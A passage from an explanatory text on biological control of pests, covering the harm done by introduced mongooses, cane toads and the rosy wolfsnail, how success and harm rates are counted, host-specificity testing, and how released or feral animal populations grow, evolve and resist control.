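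Local losses are better documented. Four bird species vanished from every Fijian island with mongooses but survive on islands without them. A survey of 18 Pacific islands found nearly 100 times as many day-active lizards on islands without mongooses. Other differences between islands could contribute to these patterns, but one experiment avoided that problem. Researchers put five pairs of mongooses on a 5.5-hectare Caribbean island, and within a year a ground lizard had disappeared. Moths that the lizard had apparently kept in check then multiplied, and the prickly pear that their caterpillars eat crashed.

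In Hawaii, mongooses are known or suspected to raid the nests of at least eight endangered birds, including the Hawaiian goose. Direct evidence is scarce because land managers who find a ruined nest can seldom tell which mammal raided it. However, one study found the remains of Hawaiian petrels in 5 of 86 mongoose droppings.

### The rosy wolfsnail

The giant African snail can grow to the length of a hand and eats hundreds of kinds of plants. It reached Hawaii in 1936 and spread to many other Pacific islands, where it damaged gardens and crops. A snail can lay several hundred eggs at a time.

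Hawaii's agriculture department tried more than a dozen kinds of carnivorous snail against the giant African snail. In 1955 it released about 600 rosy wolfsnails from Florida. The wolfsnail hunts by following other snails' slime trails and moves much faster than they do. It swallows small snails whole and eats larger ones out of their shells. Giant African snails later became scarcer in parts of Hawaii, and officials elsewhere took this as evidence that the wolfsnail worked. French Polynesia released wolfsnails on Tahiti in 1974 and on neighbouring Moorea in 1977.

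*A tale of two snails*, a 1996 review by Laure Civeyrel and Daniel Simberloff, found no good evidence that the wolfsnail had controlled the giant African snail anywhere. Giant African snail populations often boom after they arrive and then collapse on their own, possibly because of disease, and they have also declined on islands without wolfsnails.

Wolfsnails eat young giant African snails, but the adults are large and awkward to eat. In 1993, Owen Griffiths and colleagues studied the diet of wolfsnails in Mauritius and found that they preferred smaller snails. On Pacific islands, many of the smaller snails were native species that lived nowhere else. Wolfsnails also climb, so they could follow slime trails into the trees where some of these species lived.

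Moorea had seven species of *Partula*, tree snails about the size of a fingertip. Biologists had studied them for decades as an example of how new species form, so they knew where each species lived before the wolfsnail came. In 1984 Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson reported that the wolfsnail was advancing across the island at about 1.2 kilometres a year and that *Partula* disappeared behind it. They predicted that almost all the remaining populations would be gone by 1986 or 1987. By 1987 the researchers could find none, although later searches found a few survivors of one species. Because the losses followed the wolfsnail across the island, the evidence against this introduced predator is unusually clear.

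The wolfsnail also reached other islands in the Society Islands, the group that includes Tahiti and Moorea. In 2003 Trevor Coote and Éric Loève found that only five of the group's 61 known species of *Partula* and closely related tree snails still lived in the wild.

Hawaii also lost many tree snails, but how much the wolfsnail contributed is less certain there. Rats, shell collectors and forest clearing had already reduced their numbers before the wolfsnail was introduced in 1955. In 1981 the US government listed all 41 species of Oahu tree snail as endangered, though many were probably already extinct. The last known *Achatinella apexfulva*, a captive snail named George, died on New Year's Day 2019.

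*Partula hyalina*, a white-shelled tree snail that lives along sunny forest edges on Tahiti, may have survived because wolfsnails avoid strong sunlight. In a 2021 study, Cindy Bick and colleagues glued light sensors a few millimetres wide to wolfsnails and put the same sensors next to resting *Partula hyalina*. The tree snails' resting places received about ten times as much light as the wolfsnails did, probably too much for a wolfsnail to hunt there for long.

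Biologists took other species into captivity before they disappeared, and zoos in Europe and North America have bred them since. This saved many species but not all. *Partula turgida* died out at London Zoo in 1996 after a parasite infected the last colony, and the last *Partula faba* died at Edinburgh Zoo in 2016.

An early attempt to return *Partula* to a fenced reserve on Moorea failed when wolfsnails got in. Since 2015, zoos have released captive-bred snails directly into the forests of French Polynesia, and by 2023 they had returned more than 20,000 snails from about 11 species and subspecies. Staff mark each snail with a dot of paint, so an adult without paint must have been born in the wild. After field workers found unpainted adults of *Partula tohiveana* on Moorea, the species moved in 2024 from "extinct in the wild" to "critically endangered" on the international Red List.

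This new population is still small and includes only one species. Wolfsnails have become much scarcer on Tahiti, perhaps because they ate most of their prey, but some remain. The released snails also face the New Guinea flatworm, another predator that people introduced to islands to kill giant African snails.

### Why the appetite did not stop at the pest

These animals were all functioning normally. The toads snapped at small moving things, the mongooses hunted small animals on the ground, and the wolfsnails followed slime trails. Each was pursuing a goal that had evolved because it led its ancestors to food. The people who released them described each animal's appetite only in terms of the pests they wanted it to eat.

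The toads' victims were also following old drives. Yellow-spotted monitors had eaten frogs safely until the toads came, and then the same habit led them to eat toads, which fatally poisoned them. Island birds had likewise nested successfully on the ground while no mammals hunted there.

Eating many kinds of food also keeps a predator numerous when one kind runs out. A predator that depends on a single prey species usually becomes scarce when that species does, which eases the pressure on the surviving prey. Mongooses can live on cockroaches and mice while they eat the last of the rails. Suppose an island has 10,000 mongooses and each eats one rail every five years. Rails would be a negligible part of the diet, but the mongooses would kill 2,000 of them a year. A predator can therefore do serious harm to a species that makes up a low percentage of its diet, because diet studies measure the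 share of the predator's food and not the share of the prey that dies.

Differences in breeding rate made this worse. A giant African snail can replace heavy losses with one clutch of eggs, whereas a *Partula* gives birth to one offspring at a time. If wolfsnails eat the same number of each, the pest may recover while the native species dies out.

### Mistakes about appetite, ability and advice

Purvis thought that the mongoose had a particular appetite for rats and none for poultry, but it would eat either. The officials who released the wolfsnail made a similar mistake, since they counted on its appetite for one snail without finding out how it would treat the others. Testing a predator's host range before release can reveal such errors, and even putting a hungry mongoose in a pen with a few chickens would have given Purvis some evidence.

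The sugar scientists' main mistake was about the toad's ability to catch cane beetles. The toad would eat the beetles, as the scientists hoped, but it could not reach them in the trees. To discover this, the scientists had to compare the toad's habits with the beetles' life cycle, which the bureau's own entomologists had spent years working out. Feeding trials would have been more informative for the mongoose than for the toad.

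The cane toad's poison does harm regardless of what the toad is trying to do. Even a perfect account of the toad's appetite would not have predicted the collapse of monitor lizard populations. Predicting that required asking what would happen to an animal that ate the toad.

People could have learned of some of these problems from earlier reports and criticism. In 1882, a year before the mongoose reached Hawaii, Espeut himself reported that quail and other ground-nesting birds had declined in Jamaica. In 1969 the American snail specialist Henry van der Schalie published *Man meddles with nature*, a critique of Hawaii's snail releases. French Polynesia released the wolfsnail five years later.

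Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist from New South Wales, was the best-known critic of the cane toad. He warned that it ate almost anything, had no enemies and bred all year, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Other scientists dismissed his fears as "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias, writes Nigel Turvey, a historian of the toad, in Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*. Turvey found that Australia's main scientific body, the sugar industry and the state and federal governments all supported the release. He blames this consensus for discouraging questions that Queensland's scientists had the information to answer.

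In late 1935, Froggatt persuaded the federal health department to ban further toad releases. Growers and the Queensland government protested, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban the following September. His decision may have mattered less than it seems, because the ban covered only new releases and thousands of young toads were already living around Gordonvale and Innisfail when it began.

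## How often biological control works and how its risks are tested

Most of the species that people have released against pests neither controlled the pest nor became pests themselves. Cane toads, mongooses and wolfsnails became serious pests, while a few other introductions worked so well that entomologists have tried to repeat them ever since.

The best-known success is the vedalia beetle, an Australian ladybird. Entomologists released it in California in 1888 against the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that was ruining citrus trees. *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions* (Kaufman and Wright, 2017) lists it among the prime examples of biological control and notes its reputation for saving the state's citrus industry. However, a parasitic fly imported against the same pest also helped. Conservationists later used the beetle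 in the Galápagos Islands, where the scale was attacking native plants.

Biological control later protected cassava, a starchy root that is a staple in much of Africa. In the early 1970s two South American pests, the cassava mealybug and the cassava green mite, reached the continent on cuttings meant for plant breeding. Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* that the pests threatened the food supply of more than 200 million people. Entomologists searched Central and South America for natural enemies and brought back *Anagyrus lopezi*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the mealybug. The wasp spread widely and has kept the mealybug scarce. In the researchers' computer model, biological control of the mealybug restored cassava yields to about 95 per cent of their earlier level, and this wasp accounted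 for most of the recovery.

### Counting pests and counting releases

Gutierrez and colleagues also report that, since the late nineteenth century, people worldwide have released more than 2,000 species of natural enemy against about 400 invasive species. These releases partly or completely controlled 226 insects and 57 weeds, and only ten cases turned out badly. The figures in *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills, 2018) seem much worse. Of 2,384 natural enemy species used against insects and other arthropods, 1,764 failed (74 per cent), as did 277 of the 449 used against weeds (62 per cent).

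Both accounts can be true, because one counts pests and the other counts the species released against them. In the campaign against the cassava green mite, entomologists brought 11 species of predatory mite from South America and released more than 11 million mites in 20 African countries between 1984 and 2001. Only three species became established, and only two of those spread widely. But green mite numbers fell by half, and cassava yields rose by a third. The campaign was therefore one partial success in one attempt if we count pests, but nine failures in 11 if we count released species.

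The 283 controlled invaders and the total of about 400 come from different sources, so dividing one by the other, which gives 71 per cent, does not produce a valid success rate. The 283 come from *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control* (Heimpel and Cock, 2017), which used a database listing 588 target insect pests. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) lists 175 target weeds. These totals give success rates of roughly 38 per cent for insects and 33 per cent for weeds. Heimpel and Cock also count an insect as controlled if a release partly suppressed it in a single country. Counting only insects controlled well enough that farmers seldom need anything else lowers the figure to 172 of 588, or 29 per cent.

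Mills's figure for arthropods has a different problem. The database contains 2,384 species of natural enemy and 620 successful introductions. The difference is exactly 1,764, so Mills seems to have subtracted introductions from species. The vedalia beetle succeeded in many countries, and each success counts as a separate introduction, so fewer than 620 species succeeded. The failure rate per species must therefore be higher than 74 per cent.

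The failure rate per introduction is higher still. The database records 6,158 introductions, an average of about ten per pest, counting each species roughly once for each country that imported it. About a third of the introductions led to a lasting population, and 10 per cent led to good control. Successes are concentrated on certain pests, so only 29 per cent of pests have been controlled. If each of ten introductions had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the figure would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent. When a natural enemy works in one country, others import it, while some pests have withstood everything that people have released against them.

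### Which harmful cases count

Heimpel and Cock wrote that "at least ten" introductions had done harm, which Gutierrez and colleagues changed to "only ten". The list includes the rosy wolfsnail and three vertebrates: the mongoose, the cane toad and the mosquitofish, a small fish released to eat mosquito larvae. The other six are insects: two parasites of other insects, the thistle weevil, and three flies that attack the seed heads of weeds.

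The list of successes covers only insects released against insects and weeds, so a fair comparison excludes the three vertebrates and the snail from the list of harms. That leaves six harmful insects among roughly 2,850 species released, or about 0.2 per cent.

Counting vertebrates separately makes biological control with insects look safer and shows how dangerous the vertebrates were. In *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, van Lenteren and Bueno (2026) reviewed the record for Latin America and the Caribbean. They found reports of harm from none of 338 foreign parasitoids (insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it) and from one of 114 foreign invertebrate predators, the harlequin ladybird. People had also introduced two foreign vertebrates, the cane toad and the mongoose, and both did harm. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate,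 but the record of 338 parasitoids is little evidence that releasing a vertebrate such as a mongoose would be safe.

A species that dies out soon after release has little chance to do lasting harm, so it may be fairer to count only those that established themselves. Of the 114 invertebrate predators, 55 are known to have done so, and counting only these raises the rate of harm from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent.

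Heimpel and Cock's rules for what counts as harm also keep the number low. They included only well-documented effects on populations of native species, mostly cases that researchers had tested with field experiments. They left out the cactus moth's damage in the United States because nobody released it there deliberately. They also left out the harlequin ladybird, which seems to be harming native ladybirds in Europe, because growers there had used it for repeated releases rather than permanent introduction. These exclusions make sense in a study of deliberate classical introductions, but someone deciding whether to release an insect should care about the harm it does after it spreads or escapes.

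Other harm may have gone unrecorded because nobody looked for it. According to van Lenteren and Bueno, people who released natural enemies seldom monitored the side effects until about 50 years ago. In 1942, for example, an entomologist working for Hawaii's sugar planters released more than 8,000 wasps of two species against a caterpillar that ate sugar cane. Kaufman and Wright report that the wasps also parasitise *Udea stellata*, a moth found only in Hawaii. Seven introduced parasitoids now attack this moth. The researchers chose it as a typical native insect that was still fairly common, so other Hawaiian insects may have similar problems that nobody has studied.

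Finally, a count of cases gives every case the same weight. The wolfsnail drove dozens of tree snail species to extinction in the wild, but it is one entry on the list, just like one of the seed flies. The number of harmful introductions can therefore be very small even if the total harm is large.

### How much harm weed control has done

Researchers have studied side effects most thoroughly for the insects, mites and fungi that people release against weeds. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 of these agents and graded their damage to other plants on a five-step scale. "Minimal" means occasional feeding, and "minor" means damage from which the plants recover. Damage rated "moderate" or higher affects the plant's population, and at "massive" the population declines rapidly and the species may disappear.

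They found no record of damage to other plants for 469 of the 512. Another 33 had minimal effects at worst, and six had minor effects. Only four, or 0.8 per cent, had reduced or threatened a plant population. These were the cactus moth and three weevils that attack thistles, and all the plants they seriously affected were cacti or thistles. Damage to crops and garden plants was always minimal.

Suckling and Sforza concede that most programmes did little monitoring after release, but they argue that someone would probably have noticed a collapsing plant population. This is plausible for a conspicuous plant in a well-studied country, but less convincing for a rare plant in a remote area, where botanists may not know how common it was to begin with. Some released species also had no chance to do harm because they failed to establish themselves, including about 36 per cent of those released against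 weeds in New Zealand. If the same share failed elsewhere, the four harmful insects should be compared with about 330 species instead of 512, which would raise the rate of harm to 1.2 per cent.

A larger review found more cases of feeding on other plants. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, searched theses and unpublished reports as well as journals, and wrote to researchers when information was missing. Of 457 agents released up to 2008, 60 (13.1 per cent) had attacked native or useful plants in the field, compared with 8.4 per cent in the earlier review. The difference probably reflects a more thorough search and different rules about which cases to include, rather than weed control becoming more dangerous in five years.

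Hinz and colleagues also distinguish attacks by how long they last. When insects have eaten most of a weed, the survivors may chew unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks. In a spillover attack, they feed on the weed's relatives but cannot maintain a population there once the weed is gone. A sustained attack is the most dangerous because the insects can live on the other plant indefinitely. Only two species released between 1991 and 2008 caused sustained attacks.

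| Harm counted | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful insects on Heimpel and Cock's list | 6 | about 2,850 species released against insects and weeds | 0.2% |
| Serious damage to a plant population (Suckling and Sforza) | 4 | 512 species released against weeds | 0.8% |
| Any recorded damage to other plants (Suckling and Sforza) | 43 | 512 species released against weeds | 8.4% |
| Any attack on native or useful plants (Hinz and colleagues) | 60 | 457 species released against weeds | 13.1% |
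| The same, counted by release | 122 | 1,517 releases against weeds | 8.0% |
| Foreign invertebrate predators in Latin America | 1 | 55 established species | 1.8% |
| Foreign vertebrate predators in Latin America | 2 | 2 species | 100% |

The record has improved over time. Of the species first released before 1961, 18.2 per cent attacked native or useful plants, compared with 9.9 per cent of those first released after 1990. This drop was just short of statistically significant, and there has been less time for any harm from the later species to appear. The decline in sustained attacks was statistically significant and is what one would expect if testing had improved, since testers try hardest to exclude insects that can live on other plants.

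### How host-specificity tests work

Before testing begins, entomologists search the weed's native range for insects that damage it and note what else these insects eat. They then bring the most promising species into quarantine.

Nobody can test an insect on every plant in a country, so testers choose a sample. Insects often recognise food by chemicals that related plants share. Testers therefore start with the weed's closest relatives and work outwards to more distant ones, usually testing fewer species at each step. They also include important crops and rare native plants. About three quarters of the attacks that Hinz and colleagues found were on plants in the same family as the weed, which supports this approach.

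Before 1961, researchers either did no testing or checked mainly that an insect would not eat crops. Over the next 30 years they tested more of the weed's relatives, but typically took them from the weed's home range. They have routinely included native plants from the country where they plan to release the insect only since about 1990. DNA studies now help them work out which of those plants are closely related to the weed.

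In a no-choice test, the insect gets only one kind of plant. The tester records whether it feeds and lays eggs, and whether its young grow into healthy adults. This imitates a place where the weed never grew or where the insect has already eaten it. In a choice test, the insect gets the weed and other plants together, which shows what it prefers. An insect that ignores a native plant while the weed is beside it may still eat that plant when the weed runs out, so a choice test alone can make an insect seem safer than it is.

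No-choice tests, by contrast, tend to overstate the risk. An insect in a small cage cannot leave to find a better plant, so it may accept one it would never use outdoors. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* describes a false positive from New Zealand. A mite that attacks gorse laid eggs on dwarf beans in tests, but it never colonises bean plants in the field. Testers can check such results with outdoor trials, where the insect can behave more normally.

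A false negative is a plant that appears safe in the tests but is harmed after the release. Tests can also be misleading if people release different insects from the ones they tested. In New Zealand, testers examined one population of a moth that attacks gorse, but the released moths came from two populations with different host ranges. The moth turned out to attack other plants, and it is one of the two recent species that Hinz and colleagues list for sustained attacks. New Zealand now allows people to release insects only from tested sources.

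After the tests, someone has to decide whether to release the insect. Landcare Research reports that New Zealand scientists abandoned a very promising weevil for controlling broom, an invasive shrub, because it might have damaged kōwhai, a native tree. In other cases, some damage to other plants may be acceptable if the weed would do more harm. The tests can estimate how much an insect will eat, but people still have to judge how much a native tree is worth compared with a pasture.

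Tests for insects that eat other insects came much later. Hoddle, Warner and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, write that until recently most entomologists in the field thought such tests unnecessary. Many also considered a wide host range an advantage, because a natural enemy could survive on other prey until the pest returned. By the same reasoning, the mongoose would have been a good choice. But Hoddle and colleagues report that the most successful natural enemies tend to be specialists, which put nearly all their effort into finding the pest and pose little threat to other species.

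### How well the tests predict damage in the field

Hinz and colleagues compared recorded attacks on plants by released insects with what people knew before each release. About half the attacks were predictable. In 93.5 per cent of the unpredicted cases, nobody had tested the plant. Testers had examined a plant and wrongly judged it safe in only four cases. Test results are therefore usually a good guide to whether an insect will attack a plant, and the weaker step is choosing which plants to test.

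False positives are much harder to count, because nobody releases rejected insects to find out what they would have done. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, instead examines five insects that had already controlled weeds in the United States. Tests had either accurately predicted or overestimated the risk these insects posed to other plants. The researchers concluded that regulators would probably not approve any of the five today. Because the study includes only successful insects, it cannot show how often strict rules also keep out harmful ones.

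Laboratory tests tend to overestimate risk. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non-target impacts* explains that an insect can usually feed on far more plants in the laboratory than it uses in the field. The cage removes obstacles such as distance, climate and the difficulty of finding a plant among many others. Kaufman and Wright tried to account for such obstacles for three of the parasitoids that attack the Hawaiian moth *Udea stellata*. They used older records from other countries to estimate the chance that each parasitoid would share the moth's habitat, be active at the same time and attack its caterpillars, then compared these predictions with attacks measured in Hawaii. The predictions were reasonable when there were good records from the parasitoid's home range, but poor when there were few. Habitat information improved the predictions.

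Feeding tests also miss some kinds of harm. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, point out that an introduced insect can compete with native species for prey, interbreed with them, or become food for other animals. In the United States, entomologists released two species of fly against spotted knapweed, a rangeland weed. The flies were very selective about their host and laid their eggs in the weed's seed heads, as intended. They became abundant without much reducing the knapweed, and deer mice ate their larvae. One study found that the extra food increased the number of mice, which can carry a virus dangerous to people.

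Suckling and Sforza consider the broader ecological harm from these flies hypothetical, and Heimpel and Cock think the problem should diminish if the knapweed finally declines. Even so, a highly specific insect can have side effects because it fails to control its target. Testers therefore have reason to ask both what an insect will eat and whether it will control its target.

### The thistle weevil and the cactus moth

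The thistle weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, is a European beetle whose larvae eat the developing seeds of thistles. Entomologists released it in the United States in 1969 to control musk thistle, which was taking over pastures. Tests had shown that it was safe for crops but could develop on thistles of the genus *Cirsium*, which has many native species in North America.

The weevil attacked native thistles, as the tests had suggested it could. Researchers found that local populations of one species, *Cirsium canescens*, declined. Native flies whose larvae need the same seeds declined too. Suckling and Sforza estimate that about 28 species of native thistle are likely to suffer some attack, though it is unclear how many are at risk of decline. They are especially concerned about Pitcher's thistle, a very rare species that the weevil could reach.

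More testing might have given a better idea of the damage, but it probably would not have prevented the release, because the people who approved it cared about pastures and crops and placed little value on native thistles. Suckling and Sforza think regulators would refuse permission today. Values had to change for that to happen, since the main warning was already available in the 1960s.

The success of the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, against prickly pear in Queensland encouraged the scientists who released the cane toad. Australia has no native cacti for the moth to harm. In the 1950s people released it on Caribbean islands, including Nevis and St Kitts, where they regarded some native prickly pears as weeds. It later reached Florida, either because people accidentally brought it or on its own.

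In Florida the moth attacks several native cacti. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on one of them, the rare *Opuntia spinosissima*, as massive, the only effect in their review with that rating. The moth could eventually attack about 87 cactus species native to North America if it reaches the south-western United States and Mexico, though the outcome is uncertain for most of them. Some species seem to be resistant, and a survey on Nevis and St Kitts 50 years after the release found no extinctions. Scientists are looking for a natural enemy of the moth, but a parasite that kills it might also kill native moths, or spread to places where people still rely on the moth to control cacti.

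People knew that the moth ate prickly pears, which made it a good choice for Australia. But releasing it in the Caribbean also exposed cacti in countries that had no say in the decision. Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of the 457 biological control agents released against weeds had spread or been accidentally carried to other countries, and that 14 of those 67 attacked native or useful plants there. A thorough test would therefore include plants from every country the insect could plausibly reach, though its descendants might still evolve.

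### The cost of caution

In 1991 the entomologist Francis Howarth published an influential review of the environmental harm from biological control, much of it in Hawaii. Five years later, Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling argued that regulators should treat introduced natural enemies as "guilty until proven innocent". Heimpel and Cock say the field shifted its focus from benefits to risks at about this time. They also report that between 1998 and 2012, an average of 1.2 introductions a year brought a pest under control for the first time, down from 4.0 a year in the previous two decades.

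Stricter approval cannot explain the whole decline. Introductions of insects against other insects had been falling since the 1970s, before the criticism had much effect. Recent successes are also undercounted, because many years can pass before an insect spreads and someone publishes the result. But in Hawaii, where the criticism was strongest and the rules became very strict, introductions fell especially steeply.

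The introductions that still went ahead were more likely to establish lasting populations. In Latin America, 51.2 per cent of introductions after 1980 did so, compared with 37.7 per cent before 1980. Van Lenteren and Bueno attribute this partly to the research that regulators began to require. In earlier decades, entomologists had often released whatever they could get in the hope that something would work. Some of the introductions that were no longer made would therefore probably have failed anyway.

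The serious harm comes from refusing an insect that would have worked, because the weed or pest keeps spreading and farmers may spray more. Heimpel and Cock describe a comparison of two ways to control the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars damage maize. The insecticide deltamethrin posed much higher risks to health and the environment than repeated releases of a parasitic wasp. A regulator who considers only the wasp's risks would miss that difference.

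A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that a release brings a benefit of size B, and let q be the chance that it does harm of size H. On average, the release is worthwhile if

pB > qH

In New Zealand, about 24 per cent of the species released against weeds brought clear benefits. Worldwide, 0.8 per cent of such species seriously harmed other plants. If these figures are used as the probabilities of benefit (p) and serious harm (q), a release is worthwhile on average unless the harm is at least 0.24 / 0.008 = 30 times as large as the benefit.

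This favours biological control of weeds as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any particular insect. The thistle weevil's chance of harming native thistles was far above 0.8 per cent, and tests had given people reason to expect this. Harm may also be underreported, which would make q too low. The hardest problem is comparing the benefit, B, with the harm, H. If a weed is crowding out native plants, both the benefit and the harm are to native species. If the benefit is cheaper beef and the harm is the loss of a native thistle, people have to decide how much each is worth.

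Regulators who reject an insect can reconsider when better evidence arrives, but nobody can recall an insect that has established itself. This is a good reason to wait for more tests, unless waiting would do serious harm. For African farmers losing their cassava to the mealybug, every year of delay meant another poor harvest.

New Zealand's law requires regulators to weigh benefits against harms. According to Heimpel and Cock, introductions there did not decline as they did in other countries. From 1998 New Zealand approved natural enemies against 11 weeds and four insects, a higher rate of approval than elsewhere, and by 2017 there was no sign that any of them had harmed the environment. This is encouraging but early evidence. In the United States, nearly 30 years passed between the release of the thistle weevil and the 1997 study that drew wide attention to its effects on native thistles.

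## What happens once released animals breed on their own

The 101 cane toads that reached Queensland alive in 1935 bred, and Australia now has roughly 200 million, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Create Gene-Edited ‘Peter Pan’ Tadpoles That Could Control Invasive Cane Toads*. That growth takes only about 21 doublings, or one about every four years. If the original toads had been sterile, the last of them would have died within a few decades, ending the damage.

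### How many animals people have to remove

Suppose a population multiplies by λ each year when nobody interferes. If people remove a fraction r of the animals and the survivors then breed, next year's population will be λ(1 − r) times this year's. It shrinks only if λ(1 − r) is less than 1, which means that

r > 1 − 1/λ

If λ is 2, people have to remove more than half the animals every year to shrink the population. If hunters remove 40 per cent, the population still grows by 20 per cent a year. If they remove 60 per cent, it shrinks by 20 per cent a year, and 1,000 animals take about 31 years to fall to one. Removing 90 per cent shortens this to just over four years.

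Crowding also changes λ. In a full habitat, many young starve or find no territory, so λ is close to 1 and almost any amount of hunting seems enough. Once hunters have thinned the population, the survivors have more food and λ rises. A hunting target based on a crowded population will therefore be too low.

Cane toads are an extreme case because a female can lay more than 30,000 eggs in one clutch, and only two of her young have to survive to replace her and a mate. If volunteers destroy 99 per cent of a clutch of 30,000, 300 eggs remain, and the tadpoles that hatch from them have less competition.

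### How cane toads evolved to spread faster

At first the toads spread through Australia at about 10 kilometres a year. They were covering 55 kilometres a year by the time Science News published *Quick-moving toads take the straight and narrow path*, partly because the toads themselves had changed.

Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006) found in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* that longer-legged toads reached new areas first. For ten months, as the invasion front passed their study site, they measured the legs of every toad they came across. A University of Waikato blog gives the correlation between relative leg length and order of arrival as −0.34 across 552 toads, so relative leg length accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in order of arrival. The same researchers, quoted in The Irish Times' *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*, found that legs in Queensland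 were longest in newly arrived populations and became shorter over the next 60 years.

Toads can evolve to travel farther even if nothing kills the slower ones. The toads that travel farthest end up together at the front of the spreading population, where they can mate only with other far-travelling toads. Some of their young inherit gene variants that aid travel from both parents, travel farther still, and become the parents at the next year's front. Biologists call this spatial sorting. It resembles selective breeding, except that the distance toads travel, rather than a breeder's choice, determines which ones mate.

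The differences seem to be at least partly genetic. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Reid's paradox revisited*, compared toads from different regions under the same conditions and found that the tendency to disperse rose steadily with distance from the original release area. Brown, Phillips and Shine (2014) found that toads at the front also moved in straighter lines. At one site where they radio-tracked toads, paths became less straight over the ten years after the first toads arrived. The young of front-line toads moved in straighter lines than those of toads from long-settled areas, and they resembled their own parents in this.

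In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues found that the longer-legged toads from the invasion front had more endurance than other toads but were no faster. They also moved more often and went farther each time. According to Rick Shine, a biologist who has studied the toads for decades, animals at the front of an invasion can move twice as far as those in settled areas. UNSW (2013) reports that earlier forecasts of the toads' spread may have been too low because researchers had tracked only established populations.

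Faster spread harms the toads. *Cane toad evolution*, a Cane Toads in Oz page by Shine's research team, describes severe spinal arthritis in many toads at the front, especially the bigger, older and longer-legged ones. Natural selection did not remove the trait, presumably because many toads had bred before the arthritis developed. Once the front has moved on, a toad gains little by travelling far, which may be why legs get shorter again.

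### How trapping can produce animals that avoid traps

People who kill animals also select among them, because the survivors are those the method missed. Suppose that 10 animals in a population of 1,000 never enter traps, and neither do their young. Each year, traps kill 90 per cent of the other animals, and then the survivors double in number.

| Year | Caught | Trap-shy | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
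| Start | – | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 891 | 20 | 198 | 218 |
| 2 | 178 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 36 | 80 | 8 | 88 |

After three years, about 91 per cent of the animals were trap-shy. The trappers caught far more than half the population in the first two years, but they never caught a trap-shy animal, so the trap-shy group grew as if there were no traps. The catch fell from 178 to 36 in the third year even though the population had started to grow again, so the catch was a misleading measure of progress.

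The example assumes that trap-shyness is completely inherited, gives perfect protection and has no drawbacks for the animal. It also assumes that no animals arrive from elsewhere and that the trappers never change their method. Real selection is usually slower because these assumptions are only partly true. For example, an animal that avoids every unfamiliar object may miss meals. If the trappers added a second method, such as dogs that found more than half of the trap-shy animals each year, that group would shrink too.

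Much of the wariness that trappers see is learned. A possum that survives a small dose of poison may avoid that bait afterwards, but its young do not inherit this avoidance. The evidence for inherited avoidance is better in fish and insects. In *Selection for Vulnerability to Angling in Largemouth Bass*, Philipp and colleagues (2009) bred one line of bass from fish that anglers had caught repeatedly and another from fish they had not caught. The difference in how easily anglers caught the two lines grew over three generations, and the heritability of vulnerability to angling was about 0.15. Pest controllers began to use sweet poisoned baits against German cockroaches in the 1980s, and within about a decade some populations refused them. These cockroaches had inherited a change in their taste cells that makes glucose taste bitter.

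Animals can also survive by luck. In 2011, conservationists dropped poisoned bait on Henderson Island in the South Pacific and killed nearly all of the island's tens of thousands of rats. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* (Amos et al., 2016) used genetic data to show that the rats found later descended from a small number of survivors, not from new arrivals. The survivors showed no sign of resistance to the poison, but the population recovered. Control that leaves some animals alive can therefore fail even if they haven't evolved to evade it. If survivors do pass on traits that help their offspring evade control, the next attempt is harder.

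### What feral pigs, cats and dingoes keep

Domesticated animals that escape also come under natural selection, but they do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors. They often lose their tameness first, because it depends partly on early contact with people. In the 1980s, the psychologist Eileen Karsh found that kittens become friendly most readily when people handle them between about two and seven weeks of age. A kitten born outdoors to a house cat can miss this handling and grow up to flee from people or fight them, although its genes have hardly changed and it might have become a pet if raised indoors. Cats also keep their ancestors' hunting behaviour, which people rarely tried to breed out of them, so they need to change little to live without an owner.

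Pigs keep some physical effects of domestication for much longer. A domestic pig's brain is about a third smaller than that of a wild boar of the same body size, and Kruska and Röhrs found in 1974 that feral pigs in the Galápagos Islands still had brains of domestic size. However, feral pigs tend to become leaner and hairier, and they often avoid people. In the United States, the comparison with wild boar is harder because nearly all the feral pigs that Smyser and colleagues (2020) tested had both domestic and wild boar ancestors. The researchers suggest that this mixed ancestry helped the pigs spread. Farmers had bred their domestic ancestors for large litters, which also benefit a feral population.

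Dingoes have lived in Australia for more than 3,000 years, which makes them a good test of which domestic traits last. They hunt kangaroos and usually breed once a year like wolves, whereas most domestic dogs can breed twice. But Smith and Litchfield (2010) found that captive dingoes could follow a person's pointing to hidden food, and Johnston and colleagues (2017) found that dingoes made eye contact with people for longer than wolves did but not as long as dogs did. Dingoes may therefore have kept part of a disposition that made their ancestors useful companions. We can't be sure how much they lost, because their ancestors left human company before modern dogs took their present form.

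Past domestication gives limited protection against a feral population, because friendly behaviour can disappear in one generation while size and fertility may persist.

### Eradicating the mongoose from Amami Ōshima

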